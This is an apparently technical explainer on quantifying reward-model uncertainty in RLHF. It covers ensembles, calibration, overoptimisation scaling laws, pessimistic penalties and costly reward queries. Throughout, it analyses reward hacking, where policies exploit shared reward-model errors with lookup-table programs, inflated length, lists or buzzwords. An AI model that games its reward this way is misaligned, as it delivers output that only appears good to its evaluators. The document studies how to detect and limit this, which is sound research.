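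The members agree perfectly about the comparison, yet a u of 4 for each program suggests almost total uncertainty. The minimum and the median are just as misleading, because they also depend on the arbitrary constants. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore add a small penalty to the training loss, proportional to (r(chosen) + r(rejected))², which pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero. In the example, every member would then give the loop about +0.5 and the recursive version about −0.5.

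The penalty applies only to training pairs, so the members' constants may still differ on unfamiliar prompts. Subtracting each member's average reward over several responses to the same prompt removes these constants. Reward models trained on individual ratings don't need this step, because the ratings determine the zero point of the reward scale.

A Bayesian linear head has the same problem in another form. If every response to a prompt shares a feature, such as being written in Python, comparisons provide no evidence about that feature's weight. Uncertainty about the weight makes u large for each response, but it cancels when the developer replaces z with z(A) − z(B). *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a similar calculation for the advantage in Dr. GRPO. If the advantage is one standard deviation from zero, there is a 16% chance that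 it has the wrong sign, in which case the update will push the policy in the wrong direction.

### Errors that every member makes

Even with a common zero, disagreement measures only part of an ensemble's error. Think of each member's error as the sum of a shared part and an individual part. Let s² be the variance of each member's error and rho the correlation between the errors of any two members. When rho is positive, the shared part has variance rho × s² and the individual part has variance (1 − rho) × s². Averaging K members divides only the individual part by K:

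variance of the averaged error = s² × (rho + (1 − rho) / K)

The shared part of the error moves every score by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the differences between members. The expected sample variance of their scores is therefore (1 − rho) × s². With five members and a correlation of 0.6, the averaged error has a variance of 0.68 s², while the expected sample variance is 0.4 s². Adding members would help very little, because the variance of the averaged error can never fall below 0.6 s².

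| Correlation, with K = 5 | Variance of the averaged error | Disagreement | Equivalent number of independent members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 s² | 1.0 s² | 5.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.44 s² | 0.7 s² | 2.3 |
| 0.6 | 0.68 s² | 0.4 s² | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 s² | 0.1 s² | 1.1 |

As the correlation rises, the ensemble becomes less accurate but its members agree more. A developer who uses disagreement to measure uncertainty will therefore trust the ensemble more as its accuracy falls.

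In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove that no calculation on the scores alone can reveal the error that all the reward models share. Suppose five reward models all give programs with comments two extra points. Either comments really make programs that much better, or all five models overrate programs with comments. The scores are the same in both cases, so only outside evidence, such as a trusted check of some programs, can show which is true.

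Afrin and Shihab also measured error correlation in real reward models and found that four of them were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. They had no measure of true quality, so they used another reward model as the standard. Random errors in that standard look exactly like errors that all four models share, so the true number may be higher than 1.5.

An ensemble of reward models is more diverse when its members have different pretraining seeds than when they differ only in their fine-tuning seeds. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models from the same pretraining run overrated one another's top choices, while models from other runs scored those choices much lower. But even separately pretrained models shared some mistakes. In one example, all of them gave a positive score to a long reply that failed to answer the question.

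Choosing models from different developers may not help much either. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) paired 15 open-weight language models and tested how often both models in a pair accepted the same false claim. They used the models' internal activations to determine each verdict. With one method of reading the activations, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, the correlation also fell, but that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The share depends on each model's error rate as well as on the correlation, so it can stay the same if a partner's errors are less correlated but more frequent. These models judged factual claims, not the quality of responses, so the percentages may not carry over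 to reward models.

Checking for contradictions can replace some of the missing outside evidence. Gorbett and colleagues also presented each claim with its opposite, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. If two models each accept both statements, they share an error, and we can tell this without knowing which statement is true. But if both models accept the false statement and reject the true one, their answers are consistent and the check misses the error.

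### Checking probabilities and bounds

A reward model is calibrated if the probabilities it predicts match how often raters make each choice. For example, raters should choose A in 80% of the comparisons where the model predicts an 80% chance of A. Researchers often measure miscalibration with the expected calibration error. They group comparisons into bins by predicted probability, take the gap between the average prediction and the observed frequency in each bin, and average the gaps, weighted by bin size. If one bin has 60 comparisons with an average prediction and an observed frequency of 60%, and another has 40 with an average prediction of 90% but an observed frequency of 75%, the error is 0.4 × 15, or 6 percentage points.

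The order of the two responses is arbitrary, so *RewardUQ* counts each comparison twice, once in each order. A model that always predicts 50% then has a calibration error of zero, even though it is useless. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, avoids this problem. The 50% model scores 0.25, while a confident, correct model scores close to zero. The two measures can rank methods differently. On one control task with three random seeds, Zhou and Biyik's method had the lowest calibration error, but an ensemble had the lowest Brier score.

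A reward model can be well calibrated on average because its errors on different kinds of prompt cancel out. Suppose a model predicts 80% for many comparisons, and raters agree 90% of the time on coding prompts but only 70% of the time on equally many creative-writing prompts. The overall frequency is 80%, but the model is underconfident on coding and overconfident on creative writing. A developer can adjust predictions after training by fitting a curve from scores to observed frequencies, but according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), one curve cannot suit every kind of prompt. The curve also becomes outdated as the policy changes and the scores drift.

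Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, extend the definition from pairs to rankings. They prove that a model can give correct probabilities for pairs but incorrect probabilities for which of several responses is best, and best-of-n sampling depends on the latter. On a reward-model benchmark, they found that calibration correlated strongly but not perfectly with accuracy. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports improvements in both with a 32-billion-parameter model that predicts a probability for each quality rating. The model reached 90.9% accuracy with a calibration error of 5.2%, compared with 69.6% and 26.7% for the baseline.

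Labels can also make a reward model overconfident. Hahami and colleagues point out that standard training data records the same win for response A whether the preference for it over response B is 51% or 99%. If a judge model always reports only the response it prefers, the reward model can't learn which wins were narrow. They suggest training on the judge's stated probability instead. The problem is smaller with labels from many individual raters, because a 51–49 split produces almost as many wins for B as for A.

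Confidence bounds need a different test because they should contain the true frequency, not equal it. For upper bounds, *RewardUQ* sorts comparisons into bins by their predicted bound and counts only how far the observed frequency rises above the bin's average bound. If that average is 70%, the error is five points when raters choose A 75% of the time and zero when they choose it 40% of the time. For lower bounds, it counts only how far the observed frequency falls below the average. The total is the same, because swapping the two responses turns a lower bound into an upper bound. This measure doesn't penalize wide ranges, so a model that gives every preference a range of 0% to 100% has zero error.

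### Comparing the methods on equal terms

Most research teams had adopted one method without testing the others. *RewardUQ*, published in February 2026 by researchers at ETH Zurich, compared four of these methods: small heads, LoRA adapters, dropout and the Bayesian linear head. The researchers tuned each method on UltraFeedback, which has about 62,000 comparisons, and also trained it on two other datasets, with about 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons. They tested every model on RewardBench, a standard benchmark for reward models.

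Some of the backbones were Alibaba's general-purpose Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The others were from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters that Skywork had already trained to predict rewards, using about 26 million comparisons. LoRA and dropout take more compute to train, so the researchers tested them only on backbones of up to 4 billion parameters.

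Their main score rewards confidence in correct predictions and penalises confidence in wrong ones. A prediction counts as confident if the intervals for the two responses don't overlap. The score is

confident correct / (correct + 0.2 × wrong) − confident wrong / (wrong + 0.2 × correct)

A model that gets 80 of 100 comparisons right (40 confidently) and 20 wrong (4 confidently) scores 40/84 − 4/36, or about 0.37. The score depends on the multiplier c because c sets the width of the intervals, and wider intervals make fewer predictions confident. The researchers set c to 2 for small heads and dropout and to 0.5 for the Bayesian head.

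The Bayesian linear head had the highest score in most settings, but small heads beat it when the training data came from UltraFeedback. The choice of backbone mattered more than the choice of method. Small heads and the Bayesian head, which both rely on frozen features, did much better on Skywork backbones than on general-purpose ones. On general-purpose backbones they did worse than LoRA and dropout, which train the whole network or adapters throughout it. Much of the Skywork advantage may come from the 26 million extra comparisons, which trained the Skywork backbones to represent the features raters care about. The result still suggests that a developer with a modest set of labels should choose the backbone before the uncertainty method.

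The methods differed less clearly in calibration. On the 0.6- and 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models, all four had a calibration error below 0.1 and a bound error below 0.01, partly because the researchers had first discarded settings that were poorly calibrated on validation data. At 32 billion parameters, however, bound error rose sharply for small heads on the general-purpose backbone.

Larger backbones brought diminishing returns. They made more predictions that were both confident and correct, but the share that were confident and wrong fell more slowly. Errors shared by all members would produce such confident mistakes, and u cannot flag them.

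*RewardUQ* did not use any of its estimates to train a policy, because the researchers wanted to separate the quality of the estimates from the details of the training algorithm. But RewardBench contains a fixed set of responses, whereas a policy in training moves towards responses that its reward model overrates. A method that ranks first on the benchmark may therefore be poor at flagging unreliable rewards for the responses that a policy learns to produce.

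## Overoptimisation and penalties for uncertain rewards

Training and best-of-n sampling both favour responses that a reward model scores highly, and some of those scores are high only because of errors. So even if the model's errors average zero over all responses, it will overrate the ones that a policy ends up producing.

### How selection turns symmetric errors into bias

Suppose the coding assistant writes 100 equally good programs, and the reward model scores each one with an independent error from a standard normal distribution. The program with the highest score is the one with the largest error, which averages about 2.5 standard deviations. The average is about 1.5 with 10 programs and about 3.9 with 10,000.

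Afrin and Shihab prove a bound that also covers responses of unequal quality. If the errors in the scores have variance v and extreme errors are no more common than under a normal distribution, the top-scoring of K responses is overrated by at most √(2v log K) on average. For 100 responses and v = 1, the bound is 3.03.

Training with a KL penalty has the same effect. The ideal policy multiplies each response's probability by exp(r~/beta). If the responses are equally good and their errors are normal with variance s², this raises the average error from zero to s²/beta. With s = 1 and beta = 0.4, the average overestimate is 2.5, about the same as for best-of-100. The KL divergence of this policy is s²/(2 × beta²), so the average overestimate equals s × √(2 × KL). This is one reason researchers usually plot rewards against the square root of the KL divergence.

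Overrating does not by itself make the chosen program worse. If programs differ in quality, and quality and error are independent and normal with a variance of 1 each, the winner out of 100 scores 3.5 above average and is really 1.8 above average. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton point out that under these assumptions the real share of the gain stays constant:

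expected r* = r~ × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

Both rewards are measured relative to their averages. More selection therefore keeps raising r*, but by less than it raises r~. r* can fall only if large errors are more common among the top scores than in this model.

A rare but large error in the reward model is enough to cause overoptimisation. Suppose one program in 1,000 is a lookup table with a true reward r* of −3 and an estimated reward r~ of 10. The reward model scores every other program exactly, and the rewards of those programs follow a standard normal distribution.

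| Programs sampled | Chance of at least one lookup table | Winner's average r~ | Winner's average r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10% | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 7.5 | −0.7 |

On a random program this reward model is right 99.9% of the time, yet with 1,000 samples it does worse than choosing at random.

### Measuring the rise and fall

Gao and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of overoptimisation. Human labels for every setting would have cost too much, so they treated the score of a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the "gold" model, as r*. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always choosing the one it scored higher. The researchers used 90,000 of these comparisons to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, then optimised a policy against each proxy using best-of-n or PPO, mostly without a KL penalty.

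In both cases the gold reward first rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, two formulas fit the gain in gold reward:

best-of-n: d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × log d)

The constants a and b depend on the method and the reward model. The peak, where the slope is zero, is at a/(2b) for best-of-n and at exp(a/b − 1) for reinforcement learning. By these formulas, best-of-n loses its whole gain when the KL divergence reaches four times its value at the peak, and reinforcement learning does so at about 7.4 times. Reinforcement learning also needed far more KL to reach its peak. KL is therefore a poor scale for comparing the two methods, although it measures optimisation well within each one.

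The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails near the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

When the proxy reward model was larger, b was smaller, so the policy's gold reward fell more slowly. Training the proxy on more comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 it barely beat chance. Larger policies gained less from optimisation, though their gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence as for smaller policies. A KL penalty worked like early stopping, because it limited how far the policy moved but did not improve the gold reward at a given KL divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

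They attribute most of the decline to responses unlike the training data. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training comparisons, a reward model may learn that length is always good, and a policy can then produce answers far longer than any that raters judged. Their experiments can't show the whole problem, because they measure quality with a gold model, which may differ from human judgment. They also count any errors that the gold model shares with the proxy as real quality.

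### How later studies extended the curves

*Direct alignment* methods, such as direct preference optimisation, also overoptimise, even without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of a gold reward. The reinforcement learning formula fit these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL, but the best-of-n formula, a quadratic in d, fit about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. The rise and fall is thus better established than its exact shape. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reproduced the rise and fall under PPO with a different family of models, OPT, and three random seeds.

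Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the peak depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one. In their model, rewards are normally distributed, and labels carry information only about the responses they cover. The best of m normal rewards lies about √(2 × log m) standard deviations above the average. So with M comparisons, the largest possible gain is roughly

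standard deviation of r* × √(2 × the smaller of KL and log M)

This leaves out a factor for how many labelled responses are relevant to a given prompt. Once KL exceeds about log M, the labels cannot support any further gain. Collecting ten times as many comparisons raises this limit by at most about 2.3 units of KL.

To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and varied M from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 responses per prompt. With the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks. A line in log M fit almost equally well, at 99.0%, while lines in √M and M explained only 80% and 57%. The advantage of √(log M) was clearer with larger proxies and noise-free labels. Under either logarithmic fit, extra labels bring rapidly diminishing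 returns. The researchers only selected or reweighted responses from the reference policy, so the rule still needs to be tested with reinforcement learning.

The theory behind the rule predicts that r* will level off, but with real reward models it can fall. The difference arises because the proxy in the theory is the expected reward given all the labels, which is right on average whichever responses the policy picks.

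Expected r* already discounts uncertain scores. For example, suppose the quality of a population of programs has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. If program A scores 3 with an error variance of 4, and program B scores 2 with an error variance of 0.25, expected r* is 0.6 for A and 1.6 for B, so B ranks higher despite its lower score. An ordinary reward model does not make this adjustment reliably, especially on unfamiliar responses, so researchers have tried adding an explicit penalty for uncertainty.

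### One formula for the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty

Pessimism means scoring an uncertain response below its mean predicted reward. But how far below? Hahami and colleagues derive an answer by imagining an adversary. Let p be the distribution of plausible rewards for one response, for instance the scores from an ensemble. The adversary may replace p with any other distribution Q to make the reward look bad, but pays a charge for moving away from p:

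effective reward = minimum over Q of [average of r under Q + beta × KL(Q, p)]

This is the KL-penalised policy problem with the sign of the reward reversed, and the same algebra solves it:

1. Write the bracket as beta times the average, under Q, of log(Q/p) + r/beta.
2. That average equals the KL divergence between Q and a reweighted copy of p, proportional to p × exp(−r/beta), minus log E[exp(−r/beta)], where E is the average under p.
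3. The divergence is zero when Q equals the reweighted copy, which leaves

effective reward = −beta × log E[exp(−r/beta)]

When beta is very large, moving away from p costs too much, and the effective reward is the mean. When beta approaches zero, the adversary can put all the weight on the lowest score, and the effective reward is the minimum. In between, a series expansion gives

effective reward = mean − variance/(2 × beta) + terms for skewness and heavier tails

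If p is normal, the later terms are zero and the variance penalty is exact, but ensemble scores may not be normal. Suppose eight of ten reward models give one program a score of 2 and the other two give it −1. Its mean score is 1.4 and its sample variance is 1.6. All ten models give a second program a score of 1.2.

| Beta | Disputed program, exact | Disputed program, variance rule | Agreed program |
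|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.32 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 1.2 |
| 0.1 | −0.84 | −6.6 | 1.2 |

At a beta of 1, the adversary raises the weight on the two low scores from 20% to 83%. This lowers the average reward to −0.50, and adding the 0.93 penalty for shifting the weights gives a total of 0.43. The disputed program has the higher mean, but the exact formula ranks the agreed one higher whenever beta is below about 4.1.

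At a beta of 0.1, the variance rule gives the disputed program a score far below any that a member of the ensemble assigned. A third program that all ten models scored −2 would therefore rank above the disputed program, even though every model scored the disputed program higher. Taking the minimum avoids that mistake but doesn't account for how many members gave a low score, so the disputed program would get −1 whether one member or nine had scored it −1.

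Hahami and colleagues nevertheless recommend the variance rule as a default for small ensembles, because a handful of scores gives a poor estimate of the distribution's shape. They also set the adversary's beta equal to the policy's, which they acknowledge is a simplification because the adversary's beta controls distrust of the reward model, while the policy's controls how far the policy moves. Their paper has no experiments.

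### When optimism would be right

The same mathematics has an optimistic branch, in which uncertainty raises the score:

optimistic reward = beta × log E[exp(r/beta)]

For the disputed program at a beta of 1, this is 1.79. The formula comes from treating exp(r/beta) as the probability that a response succeeds, with rewards shifted so that the highest possible value is zero. If one response's reward is equally likely to be 0 or −4, and another's is certainly −2, their mean rewards are equal, but at a beta of 1 their chances of success are 51% and 14%.

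Optimism about uncertain rewards suits cases where the benefit of a good result is much greater than the harm of a bad one. For example, an assistant might write several programs and keep only those that pass a thorough, trusted test. Including a program with an uncertain reward is then worthwhile, because it may be the only one that passes and a failure wastes only a little computing time.

If the aim is to maximise expected reward and the probabilities in p are right, the mean is the correct score and neither branch applies. The case for pessimism is that the probabilities are usually wrong in a particular direction, because optimising a policy for high scores favours responses that the reward model overrates. An optimistic score would push the policy further towards the responses whose rewards are most uncertain.

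### First tests of reward-model ensembles

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) compared three ways of combining the scores from an ensemble of reward models, which were the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. They followed Gao and colleagues' design using open models, with a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, a 7-billion-parameter gold model, and proxies with between 7 million and 1.3 billion parameters. Each ensemble had five reward models that differed only in their fine-tuning seeds. In some runs, they reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between raters.

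The best-of-n experiments sampled up to 12,500 responses per prompt. Over this range, there was no overoptimisation when the reward was the lowest score in the ensemble, or the mean score minus a penalty for variance between members. Using the mean alone did lead to overoptimisation when labels were noisy, because one member with a very high score can still raise the average. Compared with the average single reward model, ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

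Under PPO, pessimism reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a beta of 0.01 removed what remained, with almost no loss of gold reward. A single reward model needed a beta of 0.2, and the policy then improved much less. During training on noisy labels, the variance between ensemble members grew about 2.5-fold when the policy optimised their mean, but by only 20% under the variance penalty. This suggests that a policy trained on the mean moves towards responses that only some members overrate.

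In that last experiment, Coste and colleagues multiplied the variance by 0.1, a much smaller penalty than in Hahami and colleagues' later theory. The theory's multiplier is 1/(2 × beta), which is 50 at a beta of 0.01. The results therefore support mild pessimism, but not tying the adversary's beta to the policy's.

Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less hopeful conclusion with human labels. They tested ensembles of five on summaries of Reddit posts, replies from a helpful assistant, and summaries judged for factual accuracy. On the Reddit task with the largest reward models, a bigger reward model compared the best-of-n summaries with the original policy's:

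| Reward used for selection | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single reward model, on average | 85.3% |
| Mean of five with different fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% |
| Mean of five with different pretraining seeds | 90.0% |

The choice of ensemble members mattered more than the rule for combining them. Taking the mean usually gave the best or nearly the best results, and taking the minimum did worse overall, although cautious rules did slightly better with small reward models on the Reddit task. The difference from Coste and colleagues' results may come from the type of error. Randomly reversed labels affect each reward model somewhat differently, and cautious rules are good at removing such errors. Human labels can also contain patterns that every member learns.

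The amount of overoptimisation measured also depended on the evaluator. The bigger reward model had been trained on the same comparisons as the ensembles. Policies trained with reinforcement learning showed more overoptimisation when the evaluator was PaLM 2, a language model that had not seen those comparisons. A developer who checks a policy with another reward model trained on the same labels may therefore miss some of the overoptimisation.

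### Averaging weights instead of scores

*WARM* (Ramé et al., 2024) averages the parameters of several fine-tuned reward models to make a single network, which requires less computation than a full ensemble. If the models differ only in a linear output layer, the averaged network's score is exactly the mean of their scores. If whole networks are averaged, its score only approximates that mean, and the models must have started from the same pretrained model, because the internal units of separately pretrained networks don't correspond.

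This restriction excludes the ensembles that worked best for Eisenstein and colleagues, who note that researchers had tried weight averaging only on models with a shared pretraining run. The averaged network also returns only one score, so a developer cannot use it to calculate a variance penalty. Hahami and colleagues observe that averaging gains robustness but loses information about how much the models disagree.

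### Reducing the weight of uncertain rewards in GRPO

GRPO scores each response relative to its group, so one overrated response can affect the others. In an example from Pan and colleagues, a user asks for a brief, practical tip. A concise, useful answer scores 8, and a long answer full of bold text and buzzwords scores 20. The mean score of the four responses in the group is 9, so the concise answer gets an advantage of −0.15 and the long one gets +1.66.

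Their remedy, published in June 2026, uses the width of each response's conformal interval to estimate its noise variance N. It estimates the real variation in the group, S, by subtracting the average N from the observed variance. The advantage becomes

advantage = S / (S + N) × (reward − group mean) / √S

The first factor is the share of a score's deviation that reflects real quality, as in the formula for expected r*. It is close to 1 for a reliable score and close to 0 for a very uncertain one.

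Suppose the reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 1 on the three ordinary answers and 12 on the long one. The long answer's advantage then falls from +1.66 to about +0.20, as intended. But the good answer's advantage also falls, from −0.15 to about −0.33, so the update discourages it more than before. This happens because the method still compares the good answer with a mean that gives full weight to the long answer's unreliable reward of 20, and then divides by a smaller standard deviation. Applying the same reliability weights to the mean would lower it to about 5.6 and make the good answer's advantage positive.

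The conversion from interval width to noise also looks too cautious. For a 90% interval, Pan and colleagues divide the full width by 1.64, which gives twice the standard deviation of a normal error and so four times its variance. If the estimated noise exceeds the group's observed variance, S drops to a small positive floor and the whole group provides almost no learning signal. Their experiments tested only reward prediction, so the effect of these details on a trained policy is unknown.

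### Errors that no member disputes

A penalty for disagreement does not correct an error that every member of the ensemble makes. If all ten reward models give a useless lookup table a score of 2, its effective reward is 2 at every beta. The penalty can even make the choice worse. Suppose a correct program has a mean score of 2.2 and a variance of 1. It ranks above the lookup table by mean score, but at a beta of 1 the variance rule lowers its effective reward to 1.7, so the lookup table is chosen instead.

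Eisenstein and colleagues found several such errors after reinforcement learning. In their training comparisons for the assistant task, about 8% of both preferred and rejected replies were lists, but a policy trained with the ensemble wrote lists roughly half the time. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied more of the original post. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which gave them fewer chances to make mistakes. Ensemble members rewarded these habits even when they had been pretrained with different seeds.

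*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as an ensemble grows, its policy converges to the best policy for the members' average reward. Overoptimisation disappears if that average equals r*, but if the members share a bias, the policy converges to the biased target and adding more members would not help.

Afrin and Shihab's August 2026 experiments suggest that more elaborate rules for combining reward models' scores may not improve much on averaging them. They had five reward models score 32 answers to each of 120 grade-school mathematics problems. Choosing the answer with the highest mean score gave a correct answer for 10.0% of the problems. Using the minimum score, an uncertainty penalty or weights based on the correlation between the models' errors each gave 10.8%, which is one more problem. The best single model reached 7.5%, and a perfect selector would have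 reached about 37%. The model that wrote the answers was very weak, solving only about 3% of problems per attempt, so the test could have missed a modest difference between the rules.

Limiting errors that the reward models share therefore requires a method that doesn't rely on agreement between them. A KL penalty is a crude way to do this because it restricts all movement away from the reference policy, which may explain why combining it with an ensemble worked for Coste and colleagues. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest using uncertainty estimates that grow with distance from the training data. A Bayesian linear head provides such estimates, but only for features that its backbone represents.

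### What pessimism costs in exploration

A response's reward can be uncertain because the response is a trick or because it is new and good. Suppose the assistant discovers an unfamiliar way to structure a program. The reward model predicts a normally distributed reward for the new program, with a mean of 2 and a variance of 4, while a conventional program has a certain reward of 1.2. At a beta of 1, the new program's effective reward is 0. If the reference policy produces the two equally often, the ideal pessimistic policy chooses the new one 23% of the time. At a beta of 0.1, the new program's effective reward is −18 and the pessimistic policy practically never chooses it, although a policy that used only the mean reward would choose it almost every time.

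When the reward model is fixed and the developer trains the policy only once, the developer loses at most the improvement that the new style would have brought. Giving up that improvement may be sensible if a bad response would do serious harm. The loss is greater when the developer keeps collecting labels on the policy's responses, because a policy that avoids the new style produces no examples of it for raters to judge. The reward model then stays uncertain about the style, and the penalty stays in place.

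Those fresh labels could be valuable. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting training into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, would raise the final gold reward by b × d × log k. They did not test this calculation, which assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances can be added together. Coste and colleagues collected all their labels before training began and left open whether ensembles would help as much with regular updates.

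A developer can use a pessimistic reward to train the policy that users will see, and still send some uncertain responses to raters. An exploration bonus, which raises the score of uncertain responses, should be used when collecting labels, because a bad response there uses up one rating and rating a good one can correct the reward model.

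## Deciding when a reward is worth paying to observe

Whether a rating of an uncertain program is worth its price depends on how much it can improve later programs. Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a formal problem. At each step the agent chooses an action and also decides whether to make a query, which means paying a fixed cost c to see the reward. The agent earns the reward either way:

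total = sum of all rewards, seen or unseen − c × number of queries

Suppose a senior programmer charges c to grade one answer from the coding assistant. A good program helps its user even if nobody grades it, but without a grade the assistant learns nothing about whether to write such programs again. Paying to audit a program that has passed its tests buys the same kind of information.

*Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) gives a medical example. Two treatments are cheap, but having doctors evaluate the result costs £5,000 per patient. After 200 patients, the measured difference between the treatments is tiny. Ordinary reinforcement learning can't be used to decide whether to continue the evaluations, because its objective leaves out their cost.

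The problem resembles active learning, in which a program pays for labels to make a classifier accurate. However, a more accurate reward estimate is useful only if it changes what the agent does. For example, every chess game starts from the same position whatever policy the agent follows, so learning that position's reward cannot change which policy is best, and the agent should never pay for it.

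Paying to observe the reward also differs from paying to observe the state. In *Active Measure Reinforcement Learning for Observation Cost Minimization*, Bellinger, Coles and colleagues (2020) study agents that always see the reward but must pay to observe the state, like a doctor who orders a laboratory test. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects* that an agent can stop paying to observe an action's reward once it has learned the average, but may need to measure a state such as a patient's condition indefinitely because it keeps changing at random.

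### What one observation is worth

A bandit is a reinforcement learning problem without states. In each round the agent pulls one of several levers, called arms, whose average payouts it doesn't know. Suppose arm A always pays 0.5, while arm B pays either 1 every time or 0 every time, with equal probability. If the agent never observes a reward, ten pulls of either arm earn 5 on average.

Observing the reward from one pull of B reveals which kind it is. Half the time the reward is 1 and the agent stays with B. Otherwise, it switches to A. Later pulls then earn (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75 on average, which is 0.25 more per pull than without the observation. With ten pulls in total, nine remain after the query, so the observation is worth 9 × 0.25 = 2.25. The agent should pay for it if the cost c is below 2.25.

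If the agent waits until the sixth pull to observe the reward, only four pulls remain and the observation is worth 1. The same reasoning applies to bandits in general, because an agent that skips a query faces the next round with the same information and less time to use it. The best strategy is therefore to query for some number of rounds and then never again.

The calculation was easy because one observation revealed everything. Now suppose A always pays 0.7, and B pays 1 with a probability of either 80% or 20%, each equally likely, and otherwise nothing. If the agent sees B pay once, the chance that B pays at the higher rate rises to 80%, and B's expected payout rises to 0.68. That is still below 0.7, so no single result can change the agent's choice, and one query is worth nothing.

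But two successes would raise the estimate to 0.76. Suppose the agent has 1,000 pulls available and queries B once, then again only if the first pull succeeds. This plan gains about 22 on average before query costs and is worthwhile for any c below about 14, but a rule that looks only one query ahead would never make the first query.

An exact answer requires planning over every possible sequence of results. For K arms that each give a reward of 0 or 1, Krueger and colleagues put the number of situations to consider at roughly n^(2K), where n is the number of rounds. With six arms and 10,000 rounds, that is about 10^48. The agent also can't simplify the task by scoring each arm separately, because the right choice between two arms can depend on a third.

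When the problem has states, the value of a query also depends on which states the policy will visit. Schulze and Evans illustrate this with two small problems. In Late Fork, the agent passes through a fixed sequence of states and has a choice only at the end, so it should query only there. In Early Fork, the choice comes first and leads to separate paths, so every reward along those paths can affect which path is best and may be worth querying.

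### Why the usual exploration methods never pay

Agents often explore optimistically, acting as if uncertain rewards were as high as the evidence allows. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent that overestimates an action's reward tries the action, observes a lower reward and reduces its estimate.

Optimistic exploration fails when observing a reward has a query cost c. For any assumed set of rewards, taking an action and paying to observe its reward is worth exactly c less than taking the same action without paying, so an agent that plans as if its optimistic rewards were true never queries. Thompson sampling, which draws one plausible set of rewards at random and acts on it, fails for the same reason. Q-learning with random exploration may query by chance at first, but it soon learns that every action is worth less with a query than without one.

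### How the cost changes regret

Researchers compare bandit algorithms by their regret, the expected total loss relative to always pulling the best arm and never paying for an observation. As a rough calculation, suppose the average payouts of two arms differ by g, so that telling them apart takes about 1/g² observations. In an ordinary bandit, each pull of the worse arm loses only g, so the search adds about 1/g to the regret. If each observation costs c, the query fees add about c/g². An agent that doesn't search can lose g in every round, or n × g over n rounds.

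The worst gap is the one at which searching and not searching cost the same:

ordinary bandit: 1/g = n × g, so regret is about √n

costly observations: c/g² = n × g, so regret is about c^(1/3) × n^(2/3)

With a million rounds and c = 1, these are about 1,000 and 10,000, ignoring constant factors. Krueger and colleagues derive the n^(2/3) rate from the theory of partial monitoring, which covers bandits with incomplete feedback. Tucker and colleagues proved in 2023 that no algorithm can improve on c^(1/3) × n^(2/3) in the worst case.

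A very simple payment schedule can achieve this rate. *Contextual Pandora's Box* (2022) studies an agent that pays to open boxes and see their values. It splits T rounds into blocks of k and pays for feedback in one randomly chosen round of each block. If a learner with free feedback has regret r(T), the paying version has regret of at most

k × r(T/k) + c × T/k

The first term grows with k because the agent gets fewer observations, while the second shrinks because it pays less often. If r(T) is √T, the best k is (2c)^(2/3) × T^(1/3), and the total is about 1.9 × c^(1/3) × T^(2/3). For a million rounds and a c of 1, the agent pays about once every 159 rounds. This schedule is safe but inflexible, because the agent keeps paying at the same rate even after the answer is obvious.

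### Rules for when to stop

Krueger and colleagues propose a rule for bandits that adapts to the evidence, the mind-changing cost heuristic. It estimates m, the number of consecutive queries that would bring the second-best arm's estimated payout level with the best arm's. The agent pays only if

c × m < alpha × expected regret from committing to the current best arm

Here alpha controls how readily the agent pays. Suppose c is 2, m is 8 and alpha is 1, with 10,000 rounds left. Changing the agent's mind would cost about 16, so it keeps paying as long as it expects to lose more than 0.0016 per round by committing now. Because m counts a whole run of queries, the rule avoids the mistake of judging each query alone.

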